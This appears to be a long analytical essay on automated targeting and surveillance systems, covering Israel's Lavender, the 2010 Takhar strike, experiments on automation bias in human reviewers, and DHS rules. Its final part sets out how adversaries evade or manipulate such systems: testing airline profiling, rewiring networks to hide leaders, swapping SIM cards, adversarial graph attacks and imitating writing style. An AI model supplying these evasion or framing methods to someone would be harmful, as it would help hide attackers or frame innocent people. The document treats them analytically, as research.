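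Its officers also reviewed the results quickly. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

### Ninety per cent of what?

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Ynetnews also reports that this check led the army to approve extensive use of the system. Most accounts call the result "90% accuracy".

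The figure is a precision, unlike the "99% accurate" in the example city, because the staff sampled flagged people and counted how many had been flagged correctly. Applied to 37,000 people, it implies that about 3,700 had no such affiliation. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,100.

A precision this high is less surprising when the targets make up a larger share of the population. Suppose that 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants. A list of 37,000 with 90% precision would then have found 83% of them and flagged about 0.16% of everybody else. The first SKYNET result had a similar false positive rate, 0.18%, but its precision was only 0.05%, assuming there were 100 couriers. Most of the difference in precision comes from the base rate, which would be about 1 in 58 in Gaza and 1 in 550,000 in Pakistan.

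The 90% figure could be too high for several reasons. One is that it applies only to the threshold in force when the staff took the sample. Suppose that 90% of the first 20,000 people marked were militants, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, 60% of whom were militants. Precision over the whole list would fall to 76%, even if officers still quoted 90%.

The staff also judged affiliation by the army's definition. Meyer reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, and one of Abraham's sources complained that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If both the developers and the staff counted an employee of the Hamas-run government as an operative, the check would count that person as correctly identified. Under the laws of war, a civil servant or rescue worker is normally a civilian. It is unknown how many of the 90% were fighters.

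It is also unclear what evidence the staff checked the score against. If they read the same phone and social media records that produced it, they would have tended to agree with it, as the sister's detectives did in the borrowed phone example. Checking against a different kind of evidence, such as captured membership lists, would be a much stronger test.

Finally, the sample tested whether the named person was a militant, but a strike also depends on whether he still has the phone. According to B., quoted by Common Dreams, if a target had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", the army would bomb that man in his house with his family. B. said that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Checking that the target was male would not catch any of these errors. If, hypothetically, one phone in ten had changed hands, a list with 90% precision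 would lead to the right man 81% of the time.

Most of the dead could be civilians even when the army identified its target correctly. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the early weeks, according to the article as reposted by Green Social Thought. If a target list had 90% precision and each strike killed its target and five civilians, 15% of the dead would be militants. Lavender's precision therefore can't be used to work out who died in Gaza, nor can it be worked out from the death toll.

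### The army's denial and later assessments

In a statement carried by IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts. According to Meyer, the army also called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that it strikes only military targets and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians.

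In its denial, the army confirmed that something called Lavender exists, so the dispute is about what it produced and how officers used it. The army's description of the software and the testimony about its use could both be true. A database that gathers every source mentioning a man and shows how many there are does not predict anything, but an officer with a quota could use that count as a score.

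*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI about nine months into the war, concluded that nobody could fully assess the claims unless the army opened its systems. Its author, Noah Sylvia, thought the large number of targets struck supported the view that people were not analysing each one thoroughly, but was more troubled by the lack of any sign that the army learned from its errors. Abraham's sources had said that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, nobody would find out that a strike had hit the brother, and the next person to hold the phone would face the same risk.

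Human Rights Watch sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 for *Gaza*, its analysis of the army's digital tools, and had received no reply when it published the analysis later that year.

### The man in the convoy

An outsider was able to check one case in Afghanistan from start to finish. On 2 September 2010 American aircraft destroyed a car in a convoy in the northern province of Takhar, killing ten people. Ten days later ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) announced the findings of a team from the NATO-led force and two Afghan ministries. It said that the strike had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor for the province, and that the intelligence had been "extremely accurate", but that the team could not rule out civilian deaths.

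Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, concluded instead that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was in Takhar to help with a relative's campaign for parliament. Clark, who wrote the report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and officers of the Special Forces unit that carried out the attack.

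emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), a blog post that quotes the report at length, gives the unit's own account of the tracking. A detainee led analysts to a relative of his, Amin. They mapped a network of insurgents from phone calls and found that Amin had been calling a number in Kabul. The mistake came when they decided, for reasons Clark could not establish, that Amin himself had started using that SIM card and that "Zabet Amanullah" was his alias. From then on they followed the Kabul phone.

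The analysts had taken a link between two phones to mean that two men were the same person. The call could have been innocent, since a former Taliban commander could easily know a serving one. Everything the analysts saw later also fitted either man. A phone that travels to Takhar and moves along remote roads in a convoy with armed men could belong to an insurgent, or to a campaign agent in a dangerous province during an election. As with the borrowed phone, months of tracking did not show who was carrying it. The army's statement that its intelligence was accurate was true of the phone but not of the identity of the man carrying it.

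Officers told Clark that the technical evidence was irrefutable. When she pressed them about the real Zabet Amanullah, they replied that they were "not tracking a name, but targeting the telephones". Nobody had looked into his background, although he was well known locally and had once worked on human rights. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports Clark's view that watching televised election coverage or talking to local people would have exposed the error.

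The assessment team's leader, Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, publicly asked why an election official or candidate was travelling with a known terrorist. This contradiction was a reason to doubt that the terrorist was there, but Scollo treated it as a question about the official's conduct.

Clark's strongest evidence is that Amin was alive. The researchers found him in Pakistan, where Michael Semple, an expert on the Taliban, interviewed him. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* quotes Semple on how he confirmed the man's identity, and Registan, a blog on Central Asia, carries the network's reply to the military, which sets out separate biographies of the two men. Finding Amin alive is about as close to ground truth as evidence in this field gets. The man in Pakistan could still have been the wrong Amin, and the military kept insisting that the two were one person, but its claim conflicts with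 the accounts of many Afghans who had known Amanullah for years.

Clark also asked whether being close to a person on the military's kill-or-capture list was enough to turn a civilian into a presumed fighter. If it was, the other nine people who died would count as enemies because of whom they sat near or travelled with, and a mistake about one SIM card would have led to ten deaths that were all recorded as correct.

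### How far to trust a leak

Clark could check the Takhar strike because the military had named its target and the target was alive to contradict it. Most leaks can't be checked this way. A document like the SKYNET presentation is good evidence of what a team did and what it told its colleagues. In Zaidan's case, the government's lawyers argued that he could not rely on a purportedly classified document. Judge Collyer allowed him to cite it but noted that the government could attack its weight. The presentation's authenticity is not seriously in doubt, but it describes an experiment in June 2012 and does not show whether the agency later improved, abandoned or deployed the method.

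Testimony can reveal practices that documents leave out, such as approving a strike after hearing only a man's voice, or accepting targets with lower ratings on a slow day. Each claim should be weighed separately because some have more sources than others. In Abraham's article, the 20 seconds come from one officer and the civilian limits from two, while several describe the system as unreliable. The officers also chose to talk, and people troubled by what they did are more likely to do so than those who thought the system worked well. But they were describing their own part in killing civilians, which few people would invent.

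Unconnected sources support one of their claims, that tracking a phone can lead to the wrong person. The former American drone operator described targets in Yemen who lent their phones to relatives, and B. described the same thing in Gaza. In Takhar, analysts tied a phone to the wrong man, and a strike killed the person carrying it. These cases are strong evidence that phone-based targeting fails in this way in different armies and wars. They don't give an error rate, because no witness knew how many strikes had hit the right person.

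Governments hold the figures that would establish the error rate, and courts have let them keep those figures secret. Afghanistan Analysts Network reports that a London judge refused to let a case arising from the Takhar strike proceed to judicial review. In Washington, Judge Collyer let Zaidan's co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, take his case further than Zaidan had. Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, had narrowly escaped five air strikes in three months, at least one of them by a drone with a Hellfire missile, and Collyer found it plausible that he was on the kill list. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege. According to Reprieve, a legal charity that supported his case, Collyer ruled that the privilege barred the courts from continuing, and the allegations against him stayed secret.

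## Experiments on human reviewers of automated flags

Governments keep the results of lethal strikes secret, but they say publicly that a person checks the software's output before anyone acts on it. They say the same about border checks, police searches and deportations. Psychologists can test how well people catch a machine's errors without using secret files. They give people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often people notice.

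### The reviewer as a second test

A reviewer is a second test for the people whom the software has flagged. The reviewer's sensitivity, *a*, is the share of correct flags that the reviewer confirms, and the false positive rate, *b*, is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer confirms. Review then changes the odds as any other evidence would:

The table applies this to the example city, where the software flagged 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people. The reviewers' rates are invented.

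| Reviewer | a | b | Terrorists confirmed | Others confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 100% | 100% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Confirms half at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Rereads the file behind the flag | 90% | 45% | 89 | 4,500 | 2% |
| Checks an unrelated source | 90% | 1% | 89 | 100 | 47% |

Review raises precision only if *a* is larger than *b*. In the city, *a* would have to be about 101 times *b* for half the confirmed flags to be correct. A reviewer who confirms half the flags at random makes things worse, because precision stays the same and half the flagged terrorists escape. An agency therefore can't show that its reviewers are effective by counting the flags they reject, even if they reject four out of five, as Europe's passenger units did.

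To keep *b* low, a reviewer needs evidence that the software didn't have, or must interpret the same evidence better. The school staff in Kansas could recognise a homework essay by reading it. The detectives in the borrowed phone example had no extra evidence and no better way to interpret what they had.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers can show automation bias, following a machine more than its accuracy justifies, or algorithm aversion, rejecting its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because a Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and partly because of a practice of relying on its automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake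 in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner and shot it down.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

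In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability that people changed their answer was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Telling people that the AI had been tested extensively raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

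These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how readily people followed advice, not how often it misled them. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft right when chance would have produced 2.5. It is hard to call people's reliance on a machine excessive when they would otherwise be guessing.

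Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%. In the easier rounds with an AI, civilians gave in to wrong advice 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

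The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their counts suggest otherwise. The civilian figure covers 1,592 rounds, which is more than the roughly 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice that 702 people would have had in total (702 × 5 × 4/9). The 45% therefore probably includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

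The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. It could come from military training, the kind of person who enters West Point, or the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became common.

### Faces and criminal records

Checking faces is closer to police and border work. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 110 Londoners saw 160 pairs of photographs, 16 of which showed two different people. They judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the result from a real face recognition system, and judged again. They knew that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests. It made no mistakes on these pairs.

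The system's advice improved people's scores, but nobody got every pair right, although the system did. One group saw only the system's answer, "match" or "mismatch". They became more willing to say "match", even before they saw that answer, and missed more of the mismatches. Another group saw a similarity score and became less biased. They changed their minds less when the score was close to the system's threshold, where its answers were least certain.

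Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people and face recognition systems tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces, so a human check of a face match is less independent than it seems. The same research group's *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people working with a simulated system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned correct decisions and missed errors.

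Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, had 149 members of the public act as police examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a robber's photograph with three faces that software had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber, but 74% of participants picked someone in one task and 57% did in the other. If real reviewers picked someone this often when the robber was absent, their picks would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 to 1.8, even if they always recognised a robber who was on the list.

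In the first task, each face had a randomly assigned confidence score. People thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they picked all three about equally often. In the second, the faces came with random biographical notes. Among those who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 23% a former member of the Coast Guard, and 26% a man who was in prison at the time of the robbery. Some participants probably noticed the prison sentence but not its dates.

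An officer who picks a face because of the person's criminal record, and then presents the match and the record as separate pieces of evidence, has counted the record twice. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding such information, and the software's scores, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. They couldn't determine whether background information misleads people more than scores do, because the first task used only white faces and the second only Black faces.

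### Explanations and deciding first

Designers often hope that explanations will help reviewers notice when a machine is wrong. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether they do with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. The participants chose which crime hotspot to patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice, and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw one in text, graphics or both.

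No type of explanation made people better at judging when to trust the assistant. The officers were right in about four rounds out of eight and the others in about three. Officers who saw both text and graphics trusted the assistant more, rating it 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 compared with 41 for the rest, but their decisions were no better. Twelve of the other participants said they followed the AI when an explanation was hard to understand. Only about three officers saw each type of explanation. The researchers also assigned the right answers themselves, since nobody can know every place where a crime would have happened.

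Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced excessive reliance only under that condition. Highlighting a line in a warrant makes checking easier because an officer can read the line, but listing reasons why someone behaves like a courier does not.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but that three of them failed in a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice, but civilians still gave in to nearly a fifth of the wrong recommendations.

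Withholding the machine's answer may work better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers made people much more accurate when it was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this pattern.

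Explanations did improve decisions in at least one experiment. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested people who used an AI's recommendation to decide whether to grant parole, and found that information about the system's bias made their decisions fairer. Fairer decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, since a reviewer could treat two groups equally and still be wrong about many people in both.

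### When targets are rare

Reviewers also confirm too few flags when real targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect is best known from visual search, in which people look for an object in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

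Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were still about as able to tell them from other things, but they required much more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but it may be exaggerated because smaller studies found bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

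In the example city, about 1% of the people in the review queue are terrorists. Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of them, as in the original experiment, and wrongly confirms 2% of the others. The reviewer will then confirm 69 terrorists and 200 other people. Precision rises from 1% to 26%, but the city now misses 31 terrorists instead of one. Here the low-prevalence effect protects innocent people but makes the system worse at finding terrorists.

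At a passport desk, the low-prevalence effect and automation bias both make officers more likely to accept a face as a match. Almost all travellers carry their own passports, so officers get used to saying "match", and the software almost always gives the same result. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched faces when mismatches made up half the pairs, and nearly half of them when they made up 10%.

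*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners are subject to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention, which suggests that shorter shifts might help.

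Laboratory studies may overstate the effect because many of them tell people after every picture whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the shift larger. Reviewers of flags seldom get feedback, and Europe's passenger units often never learn what the police found. Without feedback, people who sort things into categories sometimes drift the other way and widen a category as real examples become rarer. An analyst who reads thousands of harmless posts might then start to call milder posts suspicious, though Caruso and colleagues add that this widening hasn't reliably appeared in visual search.

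### How close the laboratory comes to a real queue

The most realistic evidence comes from courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, the risk tool whose precision Pollanen criticised. The judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their errors about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. Many of the judges who followed a recommendation would presumably have made the same decision anyway, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove automation bias.

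Other differences between experiments and real queues probably make reviewers perform better in the laboratory. Participants judge things they can see, such as an aircraft's wing or a person's face, but phone records don't show whether a man is a courier. The advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong about half the time, which should make people wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when machines are consistently accurate, because people stop checking them. Training is also scarce. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

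An Israeli officer reported taking 20 seconds per decision with Lavender, which makes the experiments' time limits of 7 and 10 seconds less artificial, although Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong. Participants lose nothing by making a mistake. Real consequences could make an officer more careful, but also afraid to dismiss a flag on someone who might later attack.

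An agency could estimate *b* for its own reviewers by putting flags it knows to be wrong into their queue. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding the faces of similar-looking people who had died before the crime. If reviewers confirmed 60 out of 200 such flags, *b* would be about 30%.

### Does a human check exempt a system from the rules?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) treats human review as a reason to apply fewer safeguards. Under a White House memo of April 2025, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the effects of such systems, train the people who use them and let affected people appeal, unless a senior official waives the requirement. Certain uses count as high-impact by default, but an agency can decide that a particular tool isn't.

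FedScoop, a news site on government technology, counted 51 high-impact uses among the active AI tools of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. The last group includes ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people to deport. DHS did class 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

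In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that the Department of Homeland Security's reasoning rests on a myth, because people can't review an AI output without being influenced by it. Froude gives the example of surveillance towers that detect people near the border. The department says the AI "merely alerts" agents to what it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

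The department's position has some merit. If every tool that influenced an official were high-impact, the words "a principal basis" would mean very little. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes ELITE's AI as extracting addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and an officer could check those addresses by reading the documents. The experiments also don't support Froude's strongest claim, because most people rejected the AI's wrong advice about aircraft.

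But having a reviewer doesn't settle whether a tool is a principal basis for a decision. An officer who compares an address with the warrant has a separate source, whereas one who uses ELITE's map to choose a neighbourhood may have no other evidence. Reviewers also see only what a tool shows them, so even a perfect reviewer of tower alerts can't catch people the tower misses. The department could test its claim by hiding a tool's output in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the rest.

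Before the 2025 memo, Just Security had already criticised the department for classing tools as having no effect on rights because a person reviewed the output, even though the information could end up in a prosecution. In a later update to the inventory, according to FedScoop, Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason. It also deleted the risk management entries it had already filled in, removing that public account of how it had checked the tool.

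## Experiments and incidents of deliberate manipulation

In the experiments on human reviewers, researchers decided when the machine would be wrong, often at random. An adversary can instead choose errors to hide a real target, frame an innocent person, or flood the reviewers with more false flags than they can check.

The table shows what each would do in the example city, where the system normally flags 99 of the 100 terrorists. The numbers of manipulated records are invented.

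| | Terrorists flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Hiding: 80 terrorists learn to avoid a flag | 20 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| Framing: someone plants evidence against one resident | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Flooding: someone makes 90,000 harmless residents look suspicious | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |

Hiding cuts sensitivity from 99% to 20%, but the total number of flags falls by less than 1%, so the staff probably wouldn't notice. Framing one resident is even harder to see in the totals, because the city's false positive rate stays at about 1% while that resident's chance of a false flag rises from 1% to near certainty.

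Flooding works by giving reviewers more files than they can read. The clerk who could read all the flagged files in a year would now need ten years. If she read only a year's worth, picked at random, she would see the files of about 10 of the 99 flagged terrorists.

### Testing the system to see who passes

The best-known analysis of hiding concerns CAPS, a system that American airlines began using in the late 1990s to choose passengers for extra checks. It gave each passenger a secret score based on ticket purchases and flagged the highest scorers on each flight, along with a few people picked at random. In all, it flagged between 3% and 8% of passengers.

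Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out in *Carnival Booth* that keeping passengers' scores secret didn't help much, because passengers could see who got the extra checks. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights with nothing illegal in their bags, find one whom the system never picked, and assign that person the attack.

They compared CAPS with random selection at an airport that can search 8% of passengers closely. They assumed that a close search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and the ordinary check 25% of the time. Random selection then catches 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. Under CAPS, the airport picks 2% of passengers at random and 6% by score. If C is the chance that the score picks out the attacker, then

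chance of capture = 0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5 × C

The profile does better than random selection when C, the chance that it picks the person a group sends, is above 6%, and worse below that. A group that has found a member whom the system never picks reduces C to zero and the chance of capture to 26%. The capture rates of 75% for close searches and 25% for ordinary checks were guesses, but the 6% break-even point doesn't depend on them, as long as close searches work better.

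To find out how much testing this would take, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each version of the profile and each number of test flights. The real scores were secret, so they tried several bell-shaped distributions, all of which gave terrorists higher average scores than other passengers. CAPS did worse than random selection once a group required four unflagged flights before an attack, and after six the score was useless.

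These results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that any such profile is bound to be less secure than random selection. The next table applies their formula to the average scores in their simulation. The averages are 50 points for terrorists and 30 for other passengers under the moderate profile, and 70 and 20 under the accurate one.

| How the airport picks 8% of passengers | Caught if the group never tests, moderate profile | Caught if the group never tests, accurate profile | Caught if the group has found a member who always passes |
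|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 4% by score, 4% at random | 38% | 66% | 27% |
| 6% by score, 2% at random (CAPS) | 40% | 67% | 26% |
| All at random, with better ordinary checks | 43% | 43% | 43% |

CAPS is only three percentage points less likely than random selection to catch attackers who test the profile first, and at least 11 points more likely to catch those who don't. It would therefore catch more terrorists overall unless about four in five attackers tested the moderate profile first, or more than nine in ten tested the accurate one.

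But the attackers who do test may be the most dangerous. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite a Newsweek report that Mohamed Atta and the other September 11 hijackers had practised by taking the same flights they later hijacked. CAPS failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 men. A flag at that time affected only checked bags, so it couldn't have stopped anyone from carrying a knife into the cabin.

Testing is also riskier for the group than the model assumes. Under the accurate profile, only about one recruit in six would score low enough to pass regularly, so the group would have to recruit and fly many more people. Any of them could talk, and every flight would leave a booking record.

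The last row of the table shows the paper's main recommendation. If better equipment and questioning raised the ordinary check's success rate from 25% to 40%, the airport would catch 43% of attackers, whether or not the attackers had tested the system first. A group can't safely test a weapons check, because it would have to bring a weapon.

A false name can defeat a search for known people with less effort. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam, whom the French and Canadian authorities wanted, took a ferry from Canada to the United States with explosives in his car. His papers were in the name of Benni Noris, and a background check on that name found nothing. An American customs officer thought he looked nervous, searched the car and found the explosives. Chakrabarti and Strauss present this as a success for checking everyone, but an officer's impression of nervousness is also a kind of profile,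 and one case can't show how often such impressions are right.

### Hiding in a network

People can also hide by changing whom they are in contact with. Investigators who map a group often use centrality measures to look for its leader. Degree counts a person's contacts, closeness measures how few steps away everyone else is, and betweenness measures how often the person lies on the shortest path between two others. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) looked for ways to lower a leader's rank on all three without reducing the leader's influence, meaning the number of people a message from the leader would probably reach.

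Finding the best set of changes to disguise a network's leader is provably so hard in general that no known method can do it quickly for a large network. But a simple rule involving only the leader's own contacts worked well: he cuts one tie and adds new ones among the people he knows, so that his messages still arrive indirectly. Two rounds of this, applied to the network behind the September 11 attacks, were enough to disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position.

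Waniek and colleagues ran the same test on the networks behind the 2002 Bali and 2004 Madrid bombings, on parts of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on artificial networks. The leader's rank fell, and fell further when the rule allowed more changes in each round. The effect on his influence was less consistent. With four changes a round, he kept or increased his influence in four of the six cases they describe in detail.

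They also proved that someone who builds an organisation from scratch can keep its leader below his lieutenants on all three measures. In one design that meets their conditions, a leader of 400 people deals with only 20 lieutenants, who each have at least 86 contacts. No design they tried both hid the leader well on every measure and gave him strong influence in both of their models of how messages spread.

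A whole group can hide from software that looks for clusters if its members cut some ties with one another and add ties to outsiders. Waniek and colleagues tested this against seven such programs. The results varied, and Infomap was the hardest to evade.

These methods defeat a ranking, but they offer much less protection against an investigator who starts with a known member and follows contacts. A person the leader drops is still only two steps from him, and the NSA's analysts routinely went two steps from a starting number. Ending a friendship on a website also doesn't delete an agency's record that it existed. Waniek and colleagues concluded that security agencies need tools that consider what each tie means as well as the shape of the network. *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (2019) extends the problem to networks that record several kinds of tie, as an agency's files on calls, travel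 and money would.

### Swapping SIM cards

Some Taliban leaders whom American forces tracked by phone used a simpler method, according to a former drone operator who spoke to The Intercept. At a meeting, they would put all their SIM cards in a bag, mix them up and hand them out again. On average, only one man would leave with his own card, however many took part. The swap hides the leader but, as with a lent phone, endangers whoever now carries his card.

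According to the operator, some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their names in the military's system. The agency evidently tracked many of the changes, though there is no way to tell how many it missed. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator who gave his name, also said that targets had learned to change their cards and phones. SKYNET treated frequent changes as suspicious, so changing them to hide could attract attention.

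### Making an innocent person look suspicious

Any system that judges people by their contacts can be used to frame someone, because people can't choose who calls them. In STELLARWIND's first months, a call from a phone the NSA was watching could be enough to turn an American number into an FBI lead.

Newer software called graph classifiers labels each person in a network by combining that person's record with the records of those around them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), by Zügner and others, introduced Nettack, which searches for small changes that make a classifier mislabel one chosen person. According to *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), a survey of the field, Nettack allows only changes that would be hard to notice. For instance, the distribution of contacts across the network and the combinations of features that usually occur together must stay about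 the same.

The survey describes a similar attack from about the same time that altered only the ties and also worked. Mislabelling someone can hide a real target or frame a harmless person. Other attacks have no particular victim and are meant to make all of a program's results worse.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still uses Nettack for comparison. Some of Nettack's average results there have margins of error more than half as large as the averages, so an attacker couldn't count on it. Someone trying to fool an agency would also have less information than a researcher does, because he would rarely know what data the agency held or which program it used. The experiments are good evidence that such classifiers are fragile, but they don't show that anyone has framed a person in this way.

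Copying someone's writing style takes less expertise. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt asked volunteers with no knowledge of style analysis to disguise their own writing and then to imitate another author's, which took them 30 to 40 minutes. The recognition programs did no better than random guessing on the disguised writing, and the imitations fooled them 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the program. *Adversarial Stylometry*, by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, called the effect of such deception on existing methods "devastating". Other researchers later repeated the experiment with new volunteers and reached the same conclusion, though they suspected that the original results overstated how well the disguises work.

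The possibility of imitation limits how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose a program links an anonymous threat to its real author 90% of the time and to any particular innocent person 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 90. Now let x be the chance that someone has imitated that innocent person, and h the chance that the imitation works. The false positive rate for that person becomes

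f′ = f × (1 − x) + h × x

With a 5% chance of imitation and the lowest success rate in the experiment, 68%, the false match rate rises from 1% to about 4.4%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 21. Improving the program hardly helps, because the ratio would be only 26 even if it never made a mistake with honest writing. The most important number is therefore the chance of imitation, x, which depends on whether the suspect has an enemy who would do this and can't be measured by testing the program.

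The same problem affects computer code. *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects* reports an attack that deceives attribution systems by copying a chosen programmer's style. Language models can write in a requested style within seconds, whereas the volunteers needed half an hour, but the volunteers' success rates don't show how often a model's imitations would fool a recognition program. Systems like the one Lermen and colleagues built, which match accounts by details such as job, town and hobbies, may be even easier to mislead, because an impostor can copy those details from a public profile.

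### Stolen identities

A thief who uses someone else's identity doesn't need to fool any software, because the records contain the victim's name. People disagreed about whether this had happened in the cases behind Operation Ore, a British police investigation into Landslide, an American company that sold subscriptions to pornographic websites, some of which showed child abuse. In 2002 the police received the names of more than 7,000 people in Britain whose details were in the company's records.

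*Operation Ore defended* (Small and Paton, 2007) reports both sides of the dispute. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, told the BBC that the police hadn't looked for or understood the evidence of "wholesale card fraud". The police child protection agency replied that a small number of suspects might have been fraud victims, but that none of them had been prosecuted. Duncan Campbell, an expert witness, claims on his page *Operation Ore* that most of the suspects whose computers he examined had done little more than view legal pornography or were victims of card fraud. His cases came to him through the defence, so they weren't a random sample.

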